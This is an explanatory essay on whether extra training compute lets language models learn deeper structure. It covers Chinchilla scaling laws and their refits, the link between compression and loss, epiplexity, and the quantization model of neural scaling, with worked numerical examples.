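# Does more compute let language models find deeper structure in data, and does that bring them closer to AGI?

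## What does it mean for a model to find structure in data, and what does compute buy?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that predict text. Developers make one by training a neural network, a calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. They run text through the network and repeatedly change the numbers to improve its predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Developers have increased it steeply with each generation of models, and the models have become much more capable, but researchers disagree about what the models gained from the extra compute.

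One answer is that more compute lowers a model's prediction error (its loss), and that a lower loss shows the model has learned deeper structure, meaning regularities that hold across many kinds of text. On this view, learning deeper structure also brings the model closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The writer Gwern Branwen set out this view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, which OpenAI had just announced. He argued that a network first learns crude statistics, such as how often each letter occurs, and can then predict better only by learning to handle causes, logic and people's motives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made much the same claim in *The Intelligence Age* (2024), where he credited deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) with the ability to learn "the underlying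 'rules' that produce any distribution of data" (as quoted by The Decoder).

The rival claim is that the gains come from companies' spending, not from a conceptual breakthrough. Much of the support for this claim comes from enthusiasts for scale. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen called GPT-3's design "magnificently obsolete". OpenAI had taken an architecture from 2018 and made the model 117 times larger than its predecessor. Altman summarized the period by saying that deep learning worked, got better with scale, "and we dedicated increasing resources to it". In a later essay, *Three Observations*, he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources.

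Progress can come from spending more on compute while models also find deeper structure in data. We can't tell what a network learned just from knowing that money paid for its compute, and a company with no new ideas about intelligence could still pay for a model that works out the rules of arithmetic. The claim about spending matters more for forecasts. If progress came from growing budgets, it should slow when they stop growing, unless better methods make up the difference.

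### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly changes the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to make that token more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody labels the nouns or tells the model where Paris is. To get from input to output, the model converts the text into long lists of numbers, called representations. Anything it has learned about France can affect its predictions only through these lists.

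The loss measures how poorly the model predicts text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, the surprise at that token is −ln p, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A probability of one half gives a surprise of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss is the average surprise per token over text the model has not seen. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes perplexity as the effective number of choices the model has at each token.

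The loss cannot fall to zero. A writer may continue "She opened the door and saw" in many ways, and no amount of training would let a model predict with certainty which one. The loss that even a perfect predictor would have is called the irreducible loss, or the entropy of the text. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the losses from many training runs and finding where the curve would level out.

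This learning from general text is called pretraining. Developers follow it with post-training on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, or on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The formulas below describe pretraining loss and do not cover what post-training adds.

### What a hundredfold of compute buys

Loss falls with striking regularity. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the depth or width of the network had minimal effects within a wide range. A fitted formula of this sort is a scaling law. Their work is also the usual source for a short way of counting compute:

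C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a forecast. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to six. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this shortcut with a fuller count for six models and found differences of at most 10%.

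The same researchers, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses to a formula that now carries the name of Chinchilla, the larger model they went on to build:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The term with N is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The term with D is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

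Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For those figures, the formula gives a parameter penalty of 0.08 nats, a data penalty of 0.16, and a loss of about 1.937. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten takes a hundred times as much compute and lowers the predicted loss to about 1.814, a gain of 0.12 nats. In perplexity terms, the model goes from the equivalent of 6.9 equally likely choices per token to 6.1.

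That is a poor return in absolute terms, but compute can only reduce the part of the loss above 1.69, and a hundredfold increase removes half of it. The next hundredfold increase would remove about half of what is left, or 0.06 nats. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes these diminishing returns to the small exponents found for language models, and treats the power law as a local empirical model because different experiments give different slopes.

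The constants are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research group Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the exponents enough to bias its predictions. With the revised constants, the predicted loss in the worked example falls from 1.97 to 1.89, a gain of 0.09 nats.

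The irreducible loss is the least certain of these numbers. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the smaller Chinchilla runs and puts it at 1.89 to 1.91, depending on how the fit weights errors. If so, the published formula's forecast of 1.81 for the hundredfold model is impossible, because it is below the irreducible loss. These fits therefore can't be used to determine how much is left to learn from text. The form of the equation is also open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) reports that a newer formula has roughly half the error of Chinchilla's within the fitted range on one set of runs.

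None of this undermines the claim that more compute lowers loss, provided that developers spend it sensibly, which is about as well established as anything in the field. But researchers typically measure these scaling laws while holding the architecture and training data fixed, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out. Why loss follows a power law "remains unclear", according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), and what the model learns as its loss falls is a separate question.

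### What the missing nats could be

Suppose one model has a loss of 1.94 and a larger one has a loss of 1.81. What has the larger model learned that the smaller one hasn't?

The larger model may know more facts, such as the birthplace of a minor composer or the boiling point of a solvent. A fact helps only where the text depends on it. The model may also have learned rarer patterns, such as how lawyers in one country cite statutes. Such a pattern applies to a whole class of passages, so it helps with more text than a single fact does, but it doesn't help outside that class.

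Or the larger model may have found a rule that replaces many separate patterns. For example, a network could in principle memorize the sums of all million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. The schoolbook procedure needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a way of carrying, and it also works for longer numbers that never appeared in training. Of the three kinds of gain, only the discovery of rules is deeper structure, meaning a regularity that explains many others and holds in new cases. More facts and rarer patterns make a model more knowledgeable, but they give much less reason to expect it to handle unfamiliar problems.

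A one-nat reduction in loss counts the same whether the model gets it by remembering composers or by learning to add.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argues that models should learn rules when there is too much data to memorise efficiently. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that an addition procedure would take, so with little data, memorising takes less space. As the examples multiply, the stored table has to grow while the procedure stays the same size, until computing the sums takes less space than storing them. He also points out that an important ability may reduce the average prediction error very little. In a sentence about a woman named Janelle, the choice between "he" and "she" affects one word in more than seventy characters, and a model that always gets it right beats one that guesses by less than 0.02 bits per character. At roughly four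 characters to a token, the 0.12 nats per token in the worked example come to about 0.04 bits per character over all text. Most sentences do not test any particular ability, so a reduction of that size could come from many abilities like this one.

Room is not evidence, though, and Pan and colleagues offer some evidence for a duller answer. They trained models of increasing size on facts about individuals, some of whom came up far more often than others, and sorted the facts into four classes by frequency. In the smallest models the loss fell only on the commonest facts. Larger models went on to pick up the rarer classes, in order of frequency. Their theory treats text as a mixture of syntax and knowledge, and for a training set of size D it bounds the excess loss, up to logarithmic factors, by

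K/D^(1−a) + S/D

where K and S are constants for knowledge and syntax, and a, a number between 0 and 1, describes how heavily the supply of facts is weighted towards rare ones. The syntax part shrinks faster. Sentence structure turns up everywhere, so the model gets it early and cheaply, and what remains for the extra data is an ever longer tail of facts.

This nearly reverses the order in Branwen's story, in which models learn shallow material first and reasoning last. In Pan and colleagues' account, models learn the most widely shared structure first, and later gains are mostly trivia. The experiment cannot decide between the two, because a training set of facts about individuals contains no procedure like addition for a large model to discover. Branwen argues from what near-perfect prediction would require, which leaves open what networks learn on the way there. He himself worried that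 a model might only absorb more literal facts and never reach anything higher. He thought that GPT-3 had answered this worry, but its loss curve alone could not have, because a smoothly falling loss fits both accounts.

Some of the missing nats may also lie in links between distant words. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) argues that a model can detect the statistical link between two tokens only once it has seen enough data, and that the amount it needs rises as a power of the distance between them. The paper tests this on small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) trained on Wikipedia text. If this holds more widely, extra data helps partly by letting models use words from further back. Some long-range links surely reflect rules, such as that a character who has died should stay dead, but others only reflect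 topics that tend to occur together, so using more distant words doesn't necessarily mean that a model has found deeper structure.

A more basic difficulty is that the line between structure and noise depends on the computing budget. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Of all the programs that can run within a given time limit, they pick the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and the information needed to correct its predictions. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure visible at that limit. The remaining information is noise to an observer with that budget. For instance, a short program can produce the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, but no observer with realistic computing power can find any pattern in it.

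So we can speak of structure that a model finds only with more compute, but more structure in this sense need not be deeper. Finzi and colleagues discuss the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited compute can run the rules. A weaker observer is better off learning a catalogue of the shapes that form on the grid and how each one moves, which requires a longer program and gives a shallower understanding. They add that epiplexity does not guarantee that a model will do well on unfamiliar tasks.

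### Compute usually brings more data with it

In the worked example, the hundredfold increase in compute went into making the model ten times larger and training it on ten times more text. This matches Hoffmann and colleagues' conclusion that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now deliberately go far above that ratio because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use afterwards. Either way, more training compute usually means more training text as well.

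The published constants make it possible to separate the two contributions, at least on paper:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.89 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.86 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 |

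Nearly two thirds of the gain comes from the extra text, or about half with Epoch AI's revised constants. Even an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.85, if the published formula held at that size.

Extra text can improve a model with or without leading it to find deeper structure. It contains facts that the smaller collection did not, so the model may improve just by learning them. It also contains more varied examples of any underlying rules, and Branwen argues that this variety makes memorising the examples work less well than learning the rules. Comparing two commercial models cannot show which of these happened, because such models usually differ in size, amount of text and choice of text all at once.

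The same amount of compute can also produce different results. Chinchilla used about as much training compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues made Chinchilla four times smaller and trained it on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. They also switched to a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, so the changes in model size and data may not explain all of the improvement.

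## Why would better prediction require deeper regularities?

A model's loss can fall just because it has learned more facts. The argument for expecting it to learn deeper regularities as well starts from the idea that easy gains run out. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen describes how an imagined model improves as its error falls, measured in bits per character (a bit is the surprise of one fair coin toss, or 0.69 nats). Guessing at random among the 256 values of a byte gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces it to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", brings it below 3. At around 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense, and below that a few consecutive sentences can pass for human writing.

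Late in training, a language model's remaining mistakes are things like a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later. Branwen estimates that such errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the model's loss. He puts human performance near 0.7 bits per character, which leaves a gap of more than 0.4 bits between the model and humans. He argues that only reasoning about causes and people can close that gap, because the model has already learned everything easier.

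The size of the gap depends on an uncertain estimate. A passage Branwen quotes gives Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate for English, based on people guessing the next character, as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The gap could disappear if the true value is at the top of that range.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used a murder mystery to make the same argument in a 2019 talk that Finzi and colleagues quote. The text eventually reveals the criminal's name. Sutskever said that if a model can predict the name, it must have worked out from the evidence who did it.

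Suppose the novel has five suspects and runs to 500,000 characters. A model that can't tell who did it gives each name a probability of one fifth, so its loss is 2.3 bits when the culprit's name appears. A model that has worked out the culprit avoids nearly all of that loss, but averaged over the whole book the improvement is only about 0.000005 bits per character. A model can also get part of this improvement without weighing any evidence. If familiarity with the genre led it to favour the least suspicious guest, and so to give the right name a probability of one half, it would avoid 1.3 of the 2.3 bits.

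A perfect predictor couldn't rely on shortcuts like this, but real training produces predictors that are far from perfect. Branwen admitted that the reasoning felt like a magic trick. He wrote that learning the subtle material might take more text than exists, or that abstraction might need an entirely different architecture.

Some experimental evidence supports Sutskever's point. Predicting the murderer in a novel requires solving the mystery, even though the novelist can pick the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version of this with sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, generated from a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The program that generates a sequence only has to look up each step in the table. They showed a small transformer part of the table, hid the rest, and trained it to predict the sequence.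 Its loss reached the theoretical level for a predictor that reads the visible entries and also estimates the hidden ones from the symbols so far. During training, it learned to read the table before it learned to estimate the hidden entries.

A harder version of the experiment hid up to five bits of the starting state of a process that is difficult to run backwards. The networks still reached the best possible loss, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. So prediction can force a network to learn a kind of inference that the process generating the data never performs. This inference was easier to learn in the experiments than it would be from a novel, because the hidden information affected much of every sequence rather than just a few words near the end.

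### What a rule costs and what it saves

A language model can be used to compress files, and the better it predicts, the smaller the files. The usual method, arithmetic coding, turns a text into a number between 0 and 1. It divides that interval among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, keeps the section for the actual token, and repeats the process within that section for each later token. The width of the final section is the product of the actual tokens' probabilities. Specifying a number inside it takes about −log₂ of the width in bits, so each token adds about −log₂ of its own probability to the file's length. Anyone with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the text exactly. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that training a model to lower its loss is therefore the same as training it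 to produce shorter files.

In the earlier worked example, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss from 1.94 nats per token to 1.81. Using the larger model to compress text would therefore save 0.18 bits per token, or 31 gigabytes on 1.4 trillion tokens. But decompressing the text requires the model. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up 140 gigabytes and the larger one 1,400, so the compressed text and the model together take up less space with the smaller model.

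The minimum description length principle turns this trade-off into a way of choosing between explanations. The best explanation of the data x is the model H that gives the shortest total:

L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(x|H) ]

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and −log₂ P(x|H) is the number needed to encode the data using the model. Together, the two descriptions are called a two-part code. A more elaborate model is worthwhile only if it shortens the encoded data by more than it lengthens the model's description.

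Storing the answer to an addition problem with two three-digit numbers takes about 11 bits, because the answer can be anything from 200 to 1,998. If a program for addition takes 2,000 bits, a stored list of answers is shorter for up to 181 different problems, and the program is shorter beyond that. Repeated problems don't count, because the list predicts their answers as well as the program does. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so listing all the answers would take nearly 9 million bits, while the program would still take 2,000.

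The program can save space even if the text contains errors. If one sum in a hundred is wrong, encoding the exceptions takes about 0.2 bits per sum on average, so the text must contain about 185 sums before the program saves space.

Storing individual facts can also shorten the total description. Storing a composer's birthplace might take 15 bits and save 15 bits at every later mention, giving a net saving from the second later mention onward. The shortest description of a large library would therefore contain many birthplaces as well as the rules of arithmetic. Pan and colleagues also treat a language model as a two-part code, and in their experiment larger models learned increasingly rare facts.

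A deep regularity may take more bits to describe than a shallow one. Suppose an ability to weigh evidence took a million bits to write down and only saved 2.3 bits in each detective novel. The savings would exceed the million bits after about 430,000 novels. The ability would presumably also help with court reports, history and gossip, and each further use would reduce the number of novels needed. Compression favours a complicated rule only if many parts of the data share it and there is enough data for the savings to exceed the bits needed to describe it. This is the best reason to expect that learning deeper structure helps compress large and varied collections of text.

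Even if the rule for addition is the shortest description of the data, training may not find it. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, so the network can settle on a set of special cases if no small change leads from there to the rule. Experiments are needed to show whether real models learn addition as a rule.

### Epiplexity, step by step

Minimum description length in its basic form puts no limit on how long a program may run. Epiplexity adds that limit. Finzi and colleagues define it for a source X of strings n bits long and a time limit T:

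1. Consider only programs that can do two things within T steps: calculate the probability of any given string, and generate strings with those probabilities.
2. For each such program P, add its length in bits, |P|, to the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities, E[log₂ 1/P(X)].
3. Choose the program with the smallest total, and the shorter one if two are tied. Call it P*.
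4. The epiplexity is the length of that program, and the time-bounded entropy is the average cost of the data given the program:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

A string of n fair coin tosses has about n bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("all strings are equally likely") describes it as well as any longer program could. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has almost no time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Data has high epiplexity only if it contains patterns that take a long program to state and that save more bits than the program's length adds.

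Pseudorandom generators show what the time limit changes. Such a generator is a short program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. No test that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) can tell the output from coin tosses, except with a tiny advantage ε. In classical information theory the output contains only k bits of information, because everything in it follows from the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time

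n − 2 − nε < H_Poly ≤ n + c

S_Poly ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. Such an observer sees nearly all n bits as random and almost none as structure.

The proof is by contradiction. If a fast program could encode the output in clearly fewer than n bits, it would have to give those strings unusually high probabilities. Checking for high probabilities would then be a fast way to tell the strings from coin tosses. No such test exists, so H_Poly must be close to n. S_Poly and H_Poly can't add up to more than n + c, because the short program for coin tosses is always available, so S_Poly must be small. The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved.

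So compute doesn't reveal every regularity that exists, even in principle.

### Estimating structure from a training run

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how many bits it would take to describe them. Because writing out every parameter would greatly overstate this number, they use two methods that instead describe the training process that produced the network.

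Prequential coding starts with a sender and a receiver who have identical untrained networks. The sender encodes a piece of text with the network's current predictions, and both sides then train on it and move on to the next piece. At the end the receiver has the text and the trained network. Subtracting what it would have cost to encode the same text with the finished network leaves an estimate for the network itself:

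|P| ≈ Σ ( log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i) )

Here Z_i is the piece of text at step i, P_i is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the finished network. The estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the loss averaged half a bit per token above its final level over a billion tokens, the estimate would be 500 million bits, or about 62 megabytes. The method is heuristic because subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give an upper bound, and the resulting program may not run within the time limit.

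Requential coding is more rigorous than prequential estimation. A teacher network trains on the real text, and a student network trains on text that the teacher generates. At each step, the student's code grows by roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks, which is the number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's text with the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. The total is the length of an explicit code for the student, with a known running time. Requential coding typically takes two to ten times as long to compute as the prequential estimate. Prequential estimates are usually several times larger, though both methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

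Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with cellular automata, rows of on-off cells in which one of 256 possible rules sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained networks to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the networks quickly learned to predict, so epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were both low. Rule 30 produced what looked like noise, and the networks made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54, which mixes order with disorder, the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high.

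They also derive a formula for the prequential estimate from scaling laws of the Chinchilla type. With unlimited compute and a fixed text of 𝒟 tokens, it approaches

S = β/(1−β) · B · 𝒟^(1−β)

With the published Chinchilla constants, the limit for 1.4 trillion tokens is about 16 gigabytes, or some 3% of the full description of the text. Epoch AI's revised constants give about 11 gigabytes. Beyond the limit, more compute extracts no further structure unless the text grows too. With the published constants, ten times as much text raises the limit about fivefold. When compute is scarce, the estimated epiplexity grows roughly as the 0.19th power of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

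These figures support the claim that compute finds more structure, in the paper's sense, but they give little evidence about how deep that structure is. When a network gradually memorises a long list of recurring facts, its loss also stays above its final level for a long time, and the area under the loss curve doesn't distinguish between learning facts and learning rules.

### Does a larger budget always reveal more structure?

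Finzi and colleagues prove that the total of structure and apparent randomness, S_T + H_T, cannot rise when the time limit does. Any program that finishes within the shorter limit also finishes within the longer one, so raising the limit only adds candidates for the lowest total. The proof doesn't determine how each part changes. Suppose the total starts at 1,000 bits, with 100 of structure and 900 of apparent randomness. With a higher limit, structure might rise to 300 bits and randomness fall to 500, because a longer program now explains more of the data. Structure might instead fall to 20 bits, with randomness still falling to 500, because a much shorter program explains just as much.

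The paper argues that S_T should usually grow with compute, but gives a counterexample. The argument assumes that larger models learn more from each token and that returns diminish as either the model or the data grows.

The Game of Life illustrates the idea behind the counterexample. An observer without enough compute to run the rules step by step has to learn the common shapes instead, such as blocks that stay still and gliders that travel diagonally, and what happens when they collide. A larger board has more patterns worth knowing, so this observer has more to learn, while an observer with unlimited compute still needs only the same few rules. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence, and they expect a proof to be difficult.

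They did observe the effect with rule 54. They trained one kind of transformer to predict the final state directly and another to work through the intermediate states one by one. With small compute budgets, the direct version did better, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew, presumably because it learned more of the moving patterns and their collisions. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step version suddenly did better. The total description length and the epiplexity both dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned the underlying rule.

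This makes epiplexity hard to use as a measure of depth. The short rule is the deeper structure because it explains all of the moving patterns and holds in new cases, yet epiplexity fell when the network apparently found it. The authors think that such drops are uncommon, and that with natural data and realistic budgets, more compute will usually mean more structure. That seems reasonable for text, since nobody has a short program that generates the internet, but it also means that the structure models find in text may be more like a list of the moving patterns than the rule that produces them.

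### More structure doesn't guarantee transfer

A model with a higher loss can have learned more. Finzi and colleagues trained models on a large collection of online chess games in two formats. One format listed the moves and then the final board position. The other gave the position first, so the model had to infer how the players might have reached it. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, both groups of models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the models trained with the position first were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

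A model's loss measures how much it still can't predict, while epiplexity is meant to measure how much it had to learn to reach that loss. Two models trained on different data can therefore have the same loss but differ greatly in how much they have learned.

The same researchers compared web text, chess games and small images at equal compute. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. Over 99% of the information in the images appeared to be random. The researchers suggest this helps explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks, while training on images usually doesn't. Three kinds of data are too few to establish that. They also stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of what it is about, and much of that structure may be irrelevant to a given task.

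### Text-trained models can compress images and speech

If models trained on text learn regularities that other kinds of data share, they should be able to compress those data too. Delétang and colleagues tested this on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces for the language models and compared the results with standard compressors, including PNG for images and FLAC for audio. PNG and FLAC compressed the uncut data. The figures below are compressed sizes as a percentage of the original, not counting the size of the model.

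| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer, 200,000 parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 30.9 | 194.0 | 146.6 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion parameters | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

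Chinchilla, the largest model, compresses images more than PNG does and speech more than FLAC does. The paper's abstract says it shrinks images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. The paper's results table gives different figures, but Chinchilla still beats both formats. No model could compress random data. If the parameters count as part of the file, Chinchilla turns one gigabyte of data into about 140 gigabytes.

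A lower loss on text does not necessarily mean that a model will compress other kinds of data better. The small transformer with 3.2 million parameters compressed Wikipedia far better than the one with 200,000, but it did worse on images and speech, and both made those files larger than the originals. Chinchilla was trained on a much more varied set of websites, books and code, so its size may not be the only reason it did better.

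Chinchilla's training data might have included some images or sounds encoded as text, but Delétang and colleagues think this is unlikely. They attribute the result to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without any change to its parameters. Consistent with this, compression mostly improved as the models saw more of each piece.

A post titled *scaling laws for llm based data compression* repeated the test with Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data. At the end of training, the 70-million-parameter model compressed images to 51% of their original size and speech to 47%, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed them to 44% and 39%. Most of the improvement came by 410 million parameters. After only 1,000 training steps, the largest model was worse than the smallest on both images and speech, so size helped only once the models had trained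 for longer. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model compressed images slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla did in Delétang and colleagues' test (51% against 55%) but speech much worse (47% against 24%), so the set-ups evidently differ and only the trend within the Pythia family is informative.

The post suggests two possible mechanisms. The models may adapt to local patterns, such as repeated pixels or the regular cycles of a sound wave. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a model that picks this up from the first few rows of a patch can compress the rest. The models may also have learned statistical tendencies that many kinds of natural data share, such as a few values being very common and most being rare. Both would be shared structure, but neither requires a model to have learned anything about what a picture shows or what a speaker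 is saying.

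## Do scaling laws show that the added structure is deeper?

Loss falls as a power law when developers add parameters, data or compute, but the leading explanations of this don't require a model to find deeper rules as it grows. In these explanations, the curve follows from how often different regularities occur in text, or from how strongly parts of the data vary together. If one of them is right, a model could follow the curve by learning rarer and rarer details, so the curve alone wouldn't show that the model had found deeper rules.

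### Learning the most useful skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum can be a fact, an algorithm or any other basic skill, and a model either has it or lacks it. Some quanta help with many predictions and others with very few. A well-trained network should learn the most useful quanta first, and a larger network should learn more of the less useful ones.

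Suppose that each prediction depends on a single quantum, and that the share of predictions depending on the k-th quantum follows a power law:

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose also that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the predictions that depend on it. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has a loss of about

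L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) · n^−α

The second term is the loss above the irreducible level. It comes from adding up the shares of all the quanta the model still lacks. The sum of k^−(α+1) from n onwards is roughly n^−α/α, so a power law in how often each skill is needed to predict text becomes a power law in the loss.

With α = 0.5, the most common quantum, or skill, is needed for 38% of predictions and the next for 14%. A model with the 100 most common quanta lacks the right one for about 8% of predictions. That share falls to 2.4% with 1,000 quanta and 0.8% with 10,000, so each tenfold increase in quanta cuts the remaining loss by a factor of about 3.2.

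If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, so α is also the exponent for parameters. The exponent for data is smaller. Suppose a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. With D training examples, it can learn quanta up to the one for which D·p_n = τ, so n grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) and the remaining loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.5, ten times the data gives 4.6 times as many quanta and divides the remaining loss by 2.2.

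The theory therefore predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. The published Chinchilla fit has a parameter exponent of 0.34, which implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the fitted 0.28. Epoch AI's refit of the same runs matches the theory much less well. Its parameter exponent is 0.35, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. The theory in its basic form can't produce a data exponent larger than the parameter exponent.

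The derivation treats a fact, such as a composer's birthplace, the same way as a procedure, such as addition. A model learns a rule early if it helps with many kinds of text. As the model grows further, it adds skills that are needed less often, as in Pan and colleagues' experiment with facts about individuals.

Models could still learn deep structure late if some skills depend on others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for typically treating skills as independent, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A model might have to be large before it can learn a rule that needs a dozen simpler skills, or more parameters than a typical fact. But when it learns the rule would then depend on those requirements, which the exponent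 of the loss curve doesn't reveal.

### Does language modelling really divide into skills?

Michaud and colleagues built a task for which their assumptions hold by design. A network receives a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is 1, and its position selects a subtask. Each subtask has its own three positions among the other 100 bits, and the network must say whether the number of ones there is odd or even. Some subtasks come up far more often than others, following a power law with α = 0.4.

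Networks with one hidden layer learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while their average loss fell smoothly as a power law. All 500 subtasks are the same kind of problem, and none explains any of the others. So a network's loss can follow a power law without the network learning anything deeper as it grows.

The pattern was less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about ten million individual tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into vectors. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, which means the model gave them a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The researchers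 think this is because several quanta contribute to each of these predictions. They concede that learning might instead be gradual, with no separate pieces, and call the assumption of discrete pieces probably their riskiest.

They also looked for quanta inside the smallest model. For each of 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently, they calculated how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. If two tokens gave similar results, the model was probably using the same parts of the network for both. They sorted the tokens into 400 clusters by this similarity, and many of the clusters made sense, including one where the model continued a sequence of numbers.

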